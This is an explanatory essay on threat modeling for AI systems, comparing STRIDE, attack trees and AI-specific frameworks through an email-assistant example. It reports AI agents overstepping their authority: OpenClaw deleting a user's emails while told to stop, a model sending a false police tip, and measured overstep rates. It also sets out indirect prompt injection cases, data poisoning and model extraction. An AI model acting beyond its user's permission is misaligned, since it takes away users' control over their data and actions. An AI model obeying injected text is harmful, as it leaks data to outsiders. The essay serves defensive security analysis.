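# Threat modeling for AI systems: what structured methods can find and what depends on imagination

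## What threat modeling is and what it looks for in an AI system

Threat modeling means examining a description of a system, usually a drawing, and asking what could go wrong with it. Engineers prefer to do it before writing much code, because a flaw in a design is easier to fix than a flaw in a shipped product. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, a short statement of principles by fifteen practitioners and academics, defines threat modeling as analysing "representations of a system" to highlight concerns about its security and privacy.

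A threat is a way a system could be harmed or cause harm, whether through an attacker, an accident or the system's own behaviour. Many security people use the word more narrowly. *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling*, from Shostack + Associates, focuses on what malicious actors can do and mentions that some specialists use "threat" to mean the attacker. The narrower meaning leaves out too much for AI systems, since several incidents that made the news in 2026 involved no attacker.

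### The four questions

Most current threat modeling is based on four questions that Adam Shostack developed between 2006 and 2014. The first is "What are we working on?", which a team usually answers with a sketch. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024), he defends that wording against the popular variant "What are we building?" because the variant encourages a team to analyse the whole product, including finished parts that are expensive to change, instead of focusing on its current work.

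The next question is "What can go wrong?", and listing the answers is called threat elicitation. Shostack kept the wording plain so that people who don't know security terms could join in. He observes that executives may not know which technical details lead to the losses they worry about, while engineers may struggle to say what a technical fault would cost the business.

To answer "What are we going to do about it?", a team can make an attack harder, remove the feature that exposes the system to it, pass the risk to somebody else, or accept the risk. Weighing likelihood against cost is part of risk management, a separate job that other staff often do. Threat modeling produces the list of threats they work from.

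Shostack words the last question as "Did we do a good job?", which his colleagues on the Manifesto changed to "a good enough job". He grants that the change helps organisations that are just starting, but worries that it draws attention away from the long run, when a company can see whether its penetration tests and incident reports show fewer problems than they used to. Both versions are hard to answer because a team cannot count the threats missing from its list.

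Practitioners disagree about how to answer the second question, and specifically about whether a procedure can produce the list of things that could go wrong or somebody has to imagine them. Hardly anyone doubts that a team can learn to draw its system or keep track of its fixes. *Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) draws on twenty projects that the consultancy Toreon carried out for nine customers. In the one project with a breakdown of hours, finding and analysing threats took only 16 of the experts' 45 hours. But the rest of the work depends on those hours, because a team won't plan a defence against a threat it hasn't listed.

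### An email assistant as a diagram

Threat modelers usually sketch a system as a data flow diagram. The technique dates from the 1970s, when software designers used it for structured analysis, and O'Reilly's *Modeling Systems* describes it as now a standard way to present a system for threat analysis. The symbols have no formal standard. In the convention that *Threat modeling basics* teaches, rectangles stand for outside parties, circles for processes (running code), pairs of parallel lines for data stores and arrows for the flows between them. Dotted lines mark trust boundaries, which separate parts of the system that deserve different degrees of trust. According to Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, a call that crosses a trust boundary often needs authentication and authorisation, and data that crosses one may need to be checked or blocked.

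Suppose a firm gives its staff an email assistant that reads incoming mail, looks things up in company documents, and drafts and sends replies. The assistant is an AI agent, meaning a language model connected to tools that let it take actions as well as write text. Two parties are outside the software, the employee who uses it and the correspondents who write to the firm. The two processes are the agent, which consists of the model and the code that assembles its input and acts on its output, and the mail tool, which sends messages from the employee's account. The two stores are the company documents and the agent's memory, where it keeps notes from one session to the next. Eight flows connect these parts.

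| From | To | What travels | Trust boundary crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondent | Agent | Incoming mail | Edge of the firm |
| Employee | Agent | Requests and approvals | None |
| Agent | Employee | Summaries, drafts, questions | None |
| Company documents | Agent | Passages that bear on the task | None |
| Agent | Agent memory | Notes for later sessions | None |
| Agent memory | Agent | Notes from earlier sessions | None |
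| Agent | Mail tool | Commands to send a message | Edge of the mail tool |
| Mail tool | Correspondent | Outgoing mail | Edge of the firm |

The line at the edge of the firm is there because anyone can write to the address. There is another at the edge of the mail tool because the tool acts with the employee's authority, and a model's output is not reliable enough to control it without checks.

Each "None" in the table is a judgement, and some are doubtful. A supplier's brochure filed among the company documents is an outsider's text, and so is a sentence that the agent copied from an email into its memory. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises teams to treat the assembly of the model's input as a separate security boundary, because assumptions about trust accumulate unnoticed wherever a system retrieves, stores and reuses text. A team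 that relied on the diagram would inspect the incoming mail but not the documents or the memory.

### What is particular to AI

An email assistant has all the security problems of ordinary software, such as stolen passwords and badly configured servers. Four features of AI systems add to these problems.

**Data and instructions share one channel.** David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains this by comparing language models with databases. Programs send commands to a database in a language called SQL, and for years attackers could type SQL into a web form and have the database run it. Programmers learned to stop this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the values a visitor types in, so the database never runs those values as commands. A language model offers no place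 for such a separation. It receives the developer's instructions, an employee's request and a stranger's email as one run of text, and predicts what text should come next.

Prompt injection exploits this with text that a language model reads as material to work on but obeys as an instruction. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve the candidate for interview. Security people call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker has no access to the system and only writes something that it will later process. In the email assistant, a correspondent could add a line to a routine enquiry asking the assistant to attach the firm's confidential price list to its reply. If the model complies, the list travels from the company documents through the agent and the mail tool to the outsider, using only intended data flows.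 Microsoft (2025) reports that indirect injection can cause both data leaks and actions that the user never intended. It also describes a subtler leak, in which an outsider who can observe whether the system used a certain tool injects an instruction to use it or not, and so learns one bit of information at a time.

**Behaviour is learned, and it varies between runs.** The assistant learned in training how to decide whether a message is urgent, rather than following a rule a programmer wrote, and it may treat the same email differently on two occasions. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for conventional code. Microsoft points out that behaviour seen once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide, and that models perform unevenly across languages and dialects. The assistant might handle English enquiries well for months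 and then misread a customer who writes in a language that was scarce in its training data.

**Training data is an entry point.** In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or alters some of the examples from which a model learns. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes the Internet text used to train large models among the material that attackers can manipulate. The firm with the email assistant probably bought its model and has never seen the data it was trained on. The diagram shows only the system as it runs, so the training data is missing from it, and someone has to think of adding it.

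Attackers may also want the model itself. Model extraction means reconstructing a model, or a working imitation of it, from its answers to a large number of queries. NIST classes it as a compromise of privacy and names query access as the capability an attacker needs. Outside correspondents can query the email assistant, though slowly, by writing in and reading the replies. Extraction of a bought-in model is mostly the vendor's concern, but it would become the firm's if the firm had trained the model further on, say, its past negotiations.

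**An agent can do harm with no attacker present.** In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails she might archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. It removed hundreds of messages from her inbox while she repeatedly told it to stop. By her account, reported in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, the inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its working context and lost the instruction to wait. She did not claim that this explanation was complete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and was still unsure whether she had missed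 one.

Unauthorised agent action is when an agent does something outside what its user has allowed. An injected instruction can cause it, and so can an overfull inbox. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports 6,864 sandboxed runs across 24 combinations of a model and its surrounding software. Agents overstepped their authority in 23.5% of runs under benign pressures and in 17.6% under malicious injections. Those percentages depend on the situations the researchers built, so they are a poor guide to how often an assistant in a real office would overstep. The comparison between them is more useful, because in these tests a team that looked only for attackers would have missed the condition under which agents overstepped more often.

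An agent's instructions can leave it unclear what the agent is allowed to do. Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that one of its models had sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. The model had been assigned to perform example tasks on random web pages, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly prohibit submitting forms, according to the Indian Express' *Anthropic discloses rogue AI incident involving fake homicide tip to police*. Most people would have assumed that submitting forms was prohibited too. Telling agents to ask before every step would make them interrupt users unnecessarily. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a taxonomy of failures in delegated work, reports both kinds of failure: 276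 cases in which an agent took a consequential step without checking with the user, and 81 in which it asked when it should have proceeded. NIST's taxonomy would not lead a team to failures of this kind, because it covers attacks and not failures that happen without an adversary.

### What "systematise" can mean

People who disagree about whether the search for threats can be systematised often mean different things by "systematised". Some mean a repeatable procedure, so that two teams who examine the same system take the same steps and arrive at much the same list. Yskout and colleagues thought the field was far from this in 2020, and placed it on the lowest of five levels of maturity because results depended so heavily on the participants' experience. *Threat modeling in practice*, from the developer guide of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, likewise describes threat modeling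 as often less a rigorous process than asking developers to think up ways to subvert their own system.

Others mean a complete result, with no important threat missing. Repeatability does not ensure completeness, since a team that follows the same checklist every year will overlook the same threat every year. Completeness is also much harder to test. Two teams can quickly compare their lists, but finding what both missed requires a reference list, and the people who compiled it may have missed threats too.

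Automation is also a separate aim from repeatability, since a language model can list threats with no human effort but produce a different list on the next run. O'Reilly's *Automated Threat Modeling* argues that a computer can easily build and analyse the model of a system if people supply the input. Yskout and colleagues wanted the quality of the outcome to depend as little as possible on the expert's competence, but also wanted the expert to stay in control of the tools, reasoning that not all relevant knowledge can be formalised.

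The distinction between a class of threat and its instances matters even more for AI. Prompt injection is a class, and the hidden line in the CV is one instance of it. Once people know the class, finding its instances in the email assistant is close to routine. The team checks whether each flow into the model could contain text written by an outsider. Incoming mail does, company documents sometimes do, and the agent's memory may, depending on what the agent has chosen to note down. Discovering the class in the first place is a different kind of task. The term "prompt injection" dates only from 2022, so no earlier checklist could have included it by name.

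Whether a class of threat looks new depends on how broadly the old classes are described. If an old class is "data that a system treats as a command", then prompt injection is a 1990s problem in a new setting, and an engineer checking for that class might have found it. David C still considers the resemblance dangerous, because it suggests that a fix like the parameterised query exists, and he doubts that there will ever be one. Any claim about whether a method finds new classes of threat therefore needs to define "new".

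Three positions on the second question have serious defenders. One is that ordinary engineers can find the threats that matter by applying a structured method to an accurate description of the system. Another is that no method prompts for the most important threats, so finding them depends on people who can imagine how a system might fail or how an attacker might use it. The third agrees that finding these threats takes imagination, but holds that a team can organise it by choosing who takes part and what material they work from.

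## The case that finding threats can be made systematic

Microsoft has had written procedures for threat modeling since 1999, and much of the argument for structured methods comes from people who worked on those procedures. Microsoft's *Threat modeling from the front lines* (2012) says that once a team has identified a system's processes, data stores, data flows and outside parties, the list of potential threats follows automatically from six prompts called STRIDE. Shostack, who was in charge of the company's procedure in 2008, made a weaker claim that year in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*. He wanted engineers with a little security knowledge to be able to follow the procedure and be reasonably confident that they had found the important threats.

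### Why a procedure might be enough

The argument depends on threats recurring. Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard, two of Shostack's colleagues, analysed vulnerabilities from Microsoft's own records and from CVE, a public list of known software flaws. Their analysis was unpublished, but Microsoft built its procedure on it. Their main observation was that each type of part in a data flow diagram tends to face the same few kinds of threat. If so, a team can check each part of its diagram for the threats that similar parts have faced before, without having to invent attacks.

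Prompts made this way reflect one company's history. Shostack described them as focused on the problems for which Microsoft releases updates, and suggested that an organisation with different products might extend or replace them.

Most teams also have no expert to ask. Shostack assumed that most people doing threat modeling at Microsoft had received at most two hours of training in it in recent years, even though the company offered plenty of security classes. The older advice to "think like an attacker" meant nothing to many engineers, who were reluctant to admit it. He compares it to telling a security expert to think like a professional chef. Experts can brainstorm, but he saw that even their results could be incomplete and hard to repeat. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues (2006), in *Threat Modeling*, add that a team without a method is limited to what its members happen to remember at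 the time. Microsoft's *Uncover security design flaws using the STRIDE approach* presents the alternative as a process "that any developer or PM [program manager] can learn".

A procedure can be audited as well as taught. A reviewer at Microsoft could check that the final diagram matched the final code, that the team had considered every relevant prompt for every part, and that each threat had a mitigation. Named people had to sign off that the model was accurate and included all its trust boundaries. A brainstorm leaves only a list of threats, and if the list is short, a reviewer can't tell whether the system was safe or the team missed something. But even an audit of a structured procedure can confirm only that someone considered a threat such as tampering with a data store, not that they thought of the way an attacker would do it.

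In the projects that Yskout and colleagues studied, threat modeling sessions were sometimes chaotic, and people overlooked details or parts of the system. Going through a diagram part by part in a fixed order helps with these problems, even if it doesn't make anyone more imaginative.

### STRIDE, element by element

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg invented STRIDE at Microsoft. The textbook chapter *STRIDE* gives its purpose as helping developers identify the types of attack that software tends to experience. Each letter stands for the loss of a property that a secure system should have:

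- **Spoofing** is pretending to be someone or something else (loss of authentication).
- **Tampering** is changing data or code without permission (loss of integrity).
- **Repudiation** is doing something and plausibly denying it (loss of non-repudiation).
- **Information disclosure** is letting data reach someone who should not have it (loss of confidentiality).
- **Denial of service** is making a system unavailable or too slow to use (loss of availability).
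- **Elevation of privilege** is gaining powers that nobody granted (loss of authorisation).

Hernan and colleagues' version begins with the diagram and gives rules for checking it. Every data store needs a writer and a reader. Data also needs a process to move it, since it cannot travel directly from a user's head to a disk. The diagram of the email assistant breaks both rules. The agent reads the company documents, but nothing in the diagram writes them. A team that noticed this would have to ask who files documents there, and would soon come to the supplier's brochure. This is a success for the procedure, because the team needs no knowledge of AI to get that far.

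The next step is to look up which letters apply to each part. The last two columns of the table show the chart applied to the email assistant as drawn, without the missing writer.

| Type of part | S | T | R | I | D | E | Number in the assistant | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside party | ✓ | | ✓ | | | | 2 | 4 |
| Process | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 2 | 12 |
| Data store | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | | 2 | 6 |
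| Data flow | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | | 8 | 24 |
| **Total** | | | | | | | **14** | **46** |

Adding a program that employees use to file documents, with one flow in and one out, would bring 12 more questions. Shostack adds that a data store used as a log also gets the R (repudiation), because someone who wants to deny an action may try to delete the record of it.

The team then takes the 46 questions one at a time. A question such as "Could someone tamper with the agent's memory?" is only a heading, and a threat is a specific way it could happen. Several of the questions lead to something useful fairly quickly.

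| Part | Prompt | A threat the team could find |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondent | Spoofing | Someone writes in a supplier's name and asks the firm to pay into a new bank account |
| Employee | Repudiation | An employee denies approving a reply, and the log does not separate approvals from the agent's own decisions |
| Agent | Denial of service | A flood of long emails uses up the firm's budget for the model |
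| Mail tool | Elevation of privilege | The tool accepts commands from a program other than the agent, which can then send mail as the employee |
| Company documents | Information disclosure | The agent quotes from files that the employee asking has no right to open |
| Agent memory | Tampering | A sentence copied from an email stays in the notes and affects later sessions |
| Mail tool to correspondent | Information disclosure | A reply to one customer includes another customer's terms |

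An engineer with ordinary security knowledge could write most of that table in an afternoon. Some of the other cells add little, such as denial of service on the flow that carries summaries to the employee, and some repeat a threat from a neighbouring cell. Hernan and colleagues consider a little redundancy a good thing, and they tell teams not to worry much about which letter a threat belongs under.

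They also advise spending more effort on more exposed flows, which is sensible but makes the result depend on where the team drew its trust boundaries. Five of the assistant's eight flows cross no boundary. A hurried team could avoid 15 questions by skipping those five, but they include the doubtful flows from the company documents and the memory.

### Two threats the 46 questions miss

Someone who already knows about prompt injection can classify it by threat type and component. Tampering with incoming mail fits poorly, because the message arrives exactly as its sender wrote it. Elevation of privilege at the agent is a better fit, since a stranger ends up directing a program that acts with an employee's authority.

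Suppose an engineer reaches that cell without having heard of prompt injection. She would look for the usual ways an outsider gains such powers, like a missing permission check or a bug that lets input run as code. If she found neither, she could mark the cell as dealt with. To find prompt injection, she would need to know that a language model may follow instructions in the text it processes, and the chart doesn't contain that information.

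A defender of STRIDE could reply that the engineer found the right cell by using the chart, and that an engineer who understood the model might have worked out the rest. This reply has some merit. Hernan and colleagues never expected the STRIDE categories to be enough, and told teams to research the past failures of each technology they use. But a new class of threat has no past failures to research, so the engineer would have to work it out from how the model behaves, without further help from the procedure.

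STRIDE's other omission is an agent that oversteps with no attacker present. For example, an employee asks the assistant to draft a reply and it sends one. The employee is genuine, no outsider has interfered, and the agent has permission to use the mail tool. A team could stretch STRIDE's categories to cover this. Hernan and colleagues define integrity as data changing only in appropriate ways and by appropriate people, so a team could classify Summer Yue's deleted emails as tampering. But they introduce the exercise as considering how an intruder might attack, so a team that follows them will look for an intruder.

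*Taking Maestro in Stride*, by the security consultancy Bishop Fox, recommends treating AI agents as potential insider threats, because an agent can act as a user, a service and a data pipeline at once. This adds no threat categories to the STRIDE chart, where a process already has all six. It does add the agent itself to the possible sources of threats, which gives a team a reason to ask about powers the agent might use without being told to. STPA, a method from safety engineering, starts from that kind of question.

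### Attack trees

An attack tree starts with an attacker's goal and branches into the ways of achieving it. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of opening a safe. A thief could pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it is easy to open later. These are alternatives, so they go under an OR node. To overhear the combination, the thief must both listen in on the owner and get the owner to say it, so those two steps go under an AND node.

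If each step at the bottom of the tree has a cost, anyone can calculate the cost of the cheapest attack. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest child, because the attacker needs only one of them. An AND node costs the sum of its children, because the attacker needs them all.

Suppose a competitor wants a confidential document from the firm with the email assistant. In invented units, bribing an employee costs 100 and stealing a login costs 40, so the cheapest attack costs min(100, 40) = 40. If the firm improved its login security until stealing a login cost 90, the minimum would rise to 90, and the improvement would seem worth the money.

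But nobody has drawn the branch that goes through the assistant. The competitor would have to find an address the agent reads, at a cost of 2, and write an email with an injected instruction, at a cost of 1. Both steps are required, so they form an AND node with a cost of 2 + 1 = 3. The cost of the cheapest attack becomes min(100, 40, 3) = 3, and it stays at 3 after the firm pays for better logins.

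The arithmetic is exact, but it covers only the branches that someone drew. Adding a branch under an OR node can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. So if the steps and costs already in the tree are right, a forgotten branch can only make the system look safer than it is. This error can be serious, because Schneier suggests that defenders can ignore attacks that cost more than the prize is worth. A firm that valued the document at 30 would conclude from the first tree that stealing it would cost more than it was worth.

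To find the branches, Schneier says to try to think of all the attacks against a goal, then give the tree to somebody else to add to, possibly over several months. He grants that there is always a chance of forgetting an attack, and that the work takes practice and "a certain mindset". It is odd that a method supposed to replace expertise depends so much on the people using it.

He offers non-experts trees they can reuse. His tree for PGP, an email encryption program, shows that people who worry about the length of the encryption key are mostly worrying about the wrong thing, since recording the victim's keystrokes is far easier. Once an expert has drawn that tree, any team whose system includes PGP can attach it to its own. Shostack (2014), in *Attack Trees*, explains that a team uses a ready-made tree by considering at each node whether that problem, or a variant of it, affects the system.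 He warns that building trees for general use is hard even for security experts. To check a new tree for completeness, he suggests asking at each node whether the problem could happen in another way, and comparing the tree with STRIDE or a library of attacks.

Hernan and colleagues illustrate the value of reuse with an invented example in which salespeople send their figures from laptops to a central program. They work through the STRIDE letters for that flow and then consult a published tree on tampering with data flows. One question in the tree is whether the flow has a defence against replay, the repetition of a valid message, which their discussion had not covered. A salesman competing for a trip to Hawaii could have submitted the same sales twice. The attack was well known, but they remark that even seasoned security people could easily have overlooked it. A library of trees can catch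 such lapses, and its owners can add new attacks as they learn of them.

### Versions for AI

Several groups have adapted these methods for AI. The question for each is whether its new prompts came from a procedure or from people who already knew the attacks.

*Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) describes **STRIDE-AI**, which applies the letters instead to assets, meaning the things worth protecting that a machine-learning project produces and uses at each stage of its life. Mauri and Damiani examine these assets using failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering procedure in which people ask how each part of a system might fail and what would follow. The assets include the training data, which is missing from the email assistant's diagram.

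The evidence for the asset-centric method is thin. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) notes that the method was evaluated on a single use case, without users. The method does better than most on where its prompts come from, since anyone can go through a list of assets and ask how each might fail, but the list doesn't supply the answers. Data poisoning, for example, was already known by 2022, as the research on it that von der Assen and colleagues cite goes back at least to 2017.

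ThreatFinderAI, the tool that von der Assen and colleagues built, replaces the letters with a lookup. The user names a key asset and a security goal, then draws the system with symbols for 72 kinds of AI asset. The program identifies the assets in the drawing and retrieves matching threats from catalogues by OWASP, the research organisation MITRE and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA. The user then decides which threats apply, looks up countermeasures and can also estimate the likely losses.

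Unlike most of these methods, this one has been tested with users. Four experts used industry reports and academic papers to compile a threat model of a healthcare data platform, which listed 44 threats. Seven people with no stated knowledge of cybersecurity then modelled the same platform with the tool. The experts judged that four of the seven found all the relevant threats, including a pharmacist with little or no understanding of AI.

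That gives some support to the view that ordinary staff can do this work, but the participants only had to recognise threats in a list of suggestions. The tool already held 96 threats, including all 44 on the experts' list, so a person who accepted every suggestion would have missed none of those 44. The experts who wrote the reference model also marked the results.

The same paper has a case study that shows how a lookup can go wrong. A legal advisory company was considering using a language model to write objection letters from customer records and an outside service's case files. The analysis set the case files aside on the grounds that they came from a third party and were not critical to the company. It focused on the customer data and ended up with three threats: sensitive data leaking through the prompt, sensitive data appearing in the output, and theft from the customer database.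 It left out prompt injection, although the case files were outside text that could carry it. A team that ranks assets by their value to the firm can overlook low-value assets that are useful to an attacker.

*MATRA* (2026) explicitly starts from known classes of threat and aims to work out what they mean for a particular agent. It first assesses the impact on assets, then uses attack trees to judge how likely each impact is. Its case study is OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Yue's emails.

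**Intel's asset-centric method** is the most ambitious of the group. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, identify eight types of AI asset:

- inputs
- outputs
- details or explanations of outputs
- datasets
- model parameters
- criteria for validation or monitoring
- results of validation or monitoring
- hyperparameters, which are the settings for the model's design, data processing and training

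They then list nine capabilities an attacker might have over an asset. Four are degrees of reading, from seeing the whole asset down to observing only that something uses it. Four are degrees of writing, and the ninth is withholding the asset from those who need it. Eight asset types and nine capabilities make 72 combinations.

Contribute, one of the capabilities for writing, means adding to an asset without being able to read it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues identify it as the capability behind prompt injection and some poisoning attacks. In the email assistant, a correspondent has full control over his own message but cannot see the employee's request or the company documents that the agent puts beside it, so he has the Contribute capability over the model's input as a whole. A team using this grid would have to ask who can add to the model's input without being able to read it, and that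 question would lead them to incoming mail more directly than any of STRIDE's 46 questions.

This may be the best reply to the complaint that structured methods only recycle old attacks. A person could divide "write" into finer kinds without waiting for an incident, and the result applies to attacks that nobody has invented yet. The method's defenders can also point out that a team analyses its product once and reuses that analysis as new attacks appear. However, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues published the grid three years after prompt injection got its name, and they explain Contribute using attacks that were already known, so it is hard to say whether anyone would have thought the distinction worth making in 2021. The evaluation is their own case study of a system that retrieves company documents for a model to use.

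Microsoft's more recent guidance on AI also tells teams to start with assets, including users' trust and the integrity of an agent's actions. It advises teams to decide early which actions the system should never take. For an email assistant, these might include sending anything an employee has not approved. A team that wrote this down would have covered the case where the agent oversteps, whether or not an attacker is involved.

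**MAESTRO** divides a system built from AI agents into layers, and teams look for threats within each layer and threats that pass between layers. Huang (2025) introduced it in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. *MAESTRO threat modeling*, by IriusRisk, a company that sells threat modeling software, describes seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the ecosystem where agents interact.

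The layers are a useful reminder of where to look. For the email assistant, a team would consider how documents reach the agent under "data operations", and whether anyone would notice if it misbehaved under "evaluation and observability". People already knew about most of the threats and designed the framework to organize them. IriusRisk's list of what older methods miss includes data poisoning, model extraction, misaligned agents, and agents that collude or use false identities.

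MAESTRO's own proponents have tested it. Huang and Habler (2025), in *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework*, applied it to a Google protocol through which agents communicate. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes building it into an automated tool and running the tool on the code of real agents. These demonstrations show that the method identifies threats, but it would take a controlled comparison, like those researchers have run on STRIDE, to show that it identifies more or better ones than a competent team would find without it.

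**PHANTOM-B** comes from Shostack himself. Shostack (2026), in *PHANTOM-B*, accepts that STRIDE may not always cover the threats peculiar to language models, and proposes eight more prompts for those parts of a system:

- prompt injection
- hallucination, or output at odds with the facts
- anthropomorphization, or treating the model as a person
- non-explainability
- training issues, including poisoned data
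- over-reliance on the model
- missing security engineering
- biases

Each of these prompts names a problem that people had already run into, and Shostack describes the list as deeply influenced by how people were designing and deploying these systems in 2026. He compares the prompts to genres of music, which help listeners make sense of new songs. He means teams to use them to find specific threats in a system, not to sort threats into categories.

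This is consistent with Shostack's 2008 position. If threats cluster, someone has to learn what the clusters are before everyone else can work from a list of them. The method is therefore weakest while a class of threat is new, and for language models that period has been long enough to matter. *Supplemental materials for Threat Modeling* gives the planned contents of the second edition of Shostack's textbook, due in January 2027, and lists "Threats to LLMs" as a separate chapter from "STRIDE Threats".

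## The case that finding threats depends on imagination

Structured methods help least while a class of threat is new, so somebody has to find the new classes in another way. Security people often credit such discoveries to a "security mindset". Schneier (2008), in *The Security Mindset*, illustrates it with an ant farm he once opened with a friend. Instead of ants, the box held a card on which the buyer could write an address for the company to send them to. The friend was surprised that ants came by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone he named. He argues that good engineers think about how to make things work, and that people who never think about how to make them fail will miss most security problems.

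Nine years later Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed the idea in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue published by MIRI. In it, Coral, a computer security professional, tries to explain the mindset to Amber, a philanthropist, with limited success.

### Attackers do not work from the defender's list

A defender's list covers the attacks that the defender expects, but an attacker needs only one that isn't on it and may not have to break anything. Someone who has a company mail ants to an enemy fills in the order card as the company intended, and a prompt injection reaches the email assistant through data flows that the firm designed.

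Coral considers a program that takes one kilobyte of input, or 8,000 bits. There are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program do something its designer never intended, a random input has a chance of 10¹⁰⁰ / 10²⁴⁰⁰ = 10⁻²³⁰⁰ of being one of them. At a billion random inputs a second, finding one would take about 10²²⁹¹ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Random testing would never reveal the flaw, but an attacker who understands the program doesn't choose inputs at random.

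Several commenters on Schneier's essay objected that good engineers think about failure too. Another replied that engineers mostly prepare for unintelligent failures, such as floods and lightning, while security people prepare for someone who causes the failure on purpose. He also conceded that the engineer is often the better one to listen to, because accidents can be far more common than attacks. His point about accidents matters for AI agents, which can overstep their authority with no attacker involved.

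The argument about the size of the search is sound, but it also counts against imagination. A defender who brainstorms faces the same 10¹⁰⁰ bad inputs as one who uses a structured method, and neither will think of them all.

### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Coral's answer is to stop trying to win that contest. Coral calls imagining attacks and blocking them "ordinary paranoia", the easier half of the security mindset. A programmer with ordinary paranoia worries that somebody will read the file of passwords, so he encrypts the file and hides the key somewhere else. He might then encrypt that key with another. But hiding seven keys is not much safer than hiding two, because an attacker who has read the first two has probably found a way around the file system and can read the rest.

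Coral would store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can check a login against but can't turn back into the password. The system's safety then doesn't depend on keeping the file secret. When Amber suggests that security people just have better imaginations, Coral half agrees but says "that's not the key difference"; the deeper skill is noticing what a design assumes and removing the need for that assumption.

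Yudkowsky borrows an example from CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a post on a Princeton research centre's blog. Companies that didn't want replies to their automatic emails used donotreply.com in the sender's address, assuming that the replies went nowhere. Someone registered the domain and received them, including returned messages with bank statements and details of military bases in Iraq. The companies could have prevented this by working out what might arrive at that address, which takes some cleverness, but they could also have prevented it without any cleverness by not sending mail from a domain they didn't control.

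The same reasoning applies to AI agents. Yudkowsky wants a system to wait for an operator's approval before it uses a new capability, because an operator who has to notice a problem and press a stop button may be too slow. Summer Yue was in that position when she kept telling OpenClaw to stop deleting her email. If the software had required her approval for each deletion, and enforced this outside the model, it would not have mattered whether the agent remembered her instruction to wait.

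Coral suggests an exercise for finding assumptions. The analyst writes down why the system is safe, replaces every statement about success or failure with neutral facts, and asks whether they believe those facts. "Nobody can guess the password" only expresses confidence that the attacker will fail. The neutral facts might be that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, which makes it as hard to predict as 50 coin tosses, and that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. The trillion-guess limit assumes that the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, that the attack lasts less than a month, and that the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once.

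A 30-day month has 2,592,000 seconds, so with 300,000 connections each making one guess a second, the attacker gets at most 2,592,000 × 300,000 ≈ 7.8 × 10¹¹ guesses. Fifty bits allow 2⁵⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵ equally likely passwords, so the attack has about a 0.07% chance of finding a given one. This is reassuring only if users choose passwords that unpredictably, and few firms would believe they do once they saw that assumption written down.

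A team with the email assistant might start from "the assistant does what the employee asks". To restate that as neutral facts, the team would have to write something like "no sentence in an incoming email changes the commands that the model sends to the mail tool". An engineer who understood language models would not believe this, and so would have found prompt injection without knowing its name. She got less far with STRIDE's elevation-of-privilege cell, but the right sentence is much easier to choose in hindsight.

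The exercise is itself a procedure, which is awkward for anyone who thinks that no procedure can find new threats. But Coral has little faith in it and is "wildly guessing" that it might train the deeper skill. Amber gets stuck when she tries it, replacing "too hard to guess" with "enough" entropy and then "sufficient" entropy, which are still judgements about success.

### What a list can and cannot lead to

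A list records what somebody has already thought of. In the sequel, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), Amber has invested in a company planning to build drones that fly around buying and selling goods. Coral says that people building a simple Internet-connected system can look up the usual defences and use professionally checked software. The drone company has nothing to look up, because nobody has established good practice for such a system.

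So the strength of this argument depends on how much of a system is new. Most of the email assistant is familiar technology. Its servers, accounts and file permissions have well-known weaknesses, which a catalogue covers better than a brainstorm would.

A list could also have led to some of Schneier's own examples. He describes a student who collected her car after a service by giving only her last name, and who then wondered whether a thief could do the same. This is spoofing, and a team that applied the STRIDE chart to the service desk would very likely have found it. To her credit, the student asked the question without being told to analyse the dealership. Schneier's remark about SmartWater is harder to derive. SmartWater is a liquid that owners paint on their valuables, with an identifier in it that shows whose they are. He proposed painting his own on somebody else's valuables and calling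 the police. A team could classify that as spoofing afterwards, but the prompt alone might not have suggested it.

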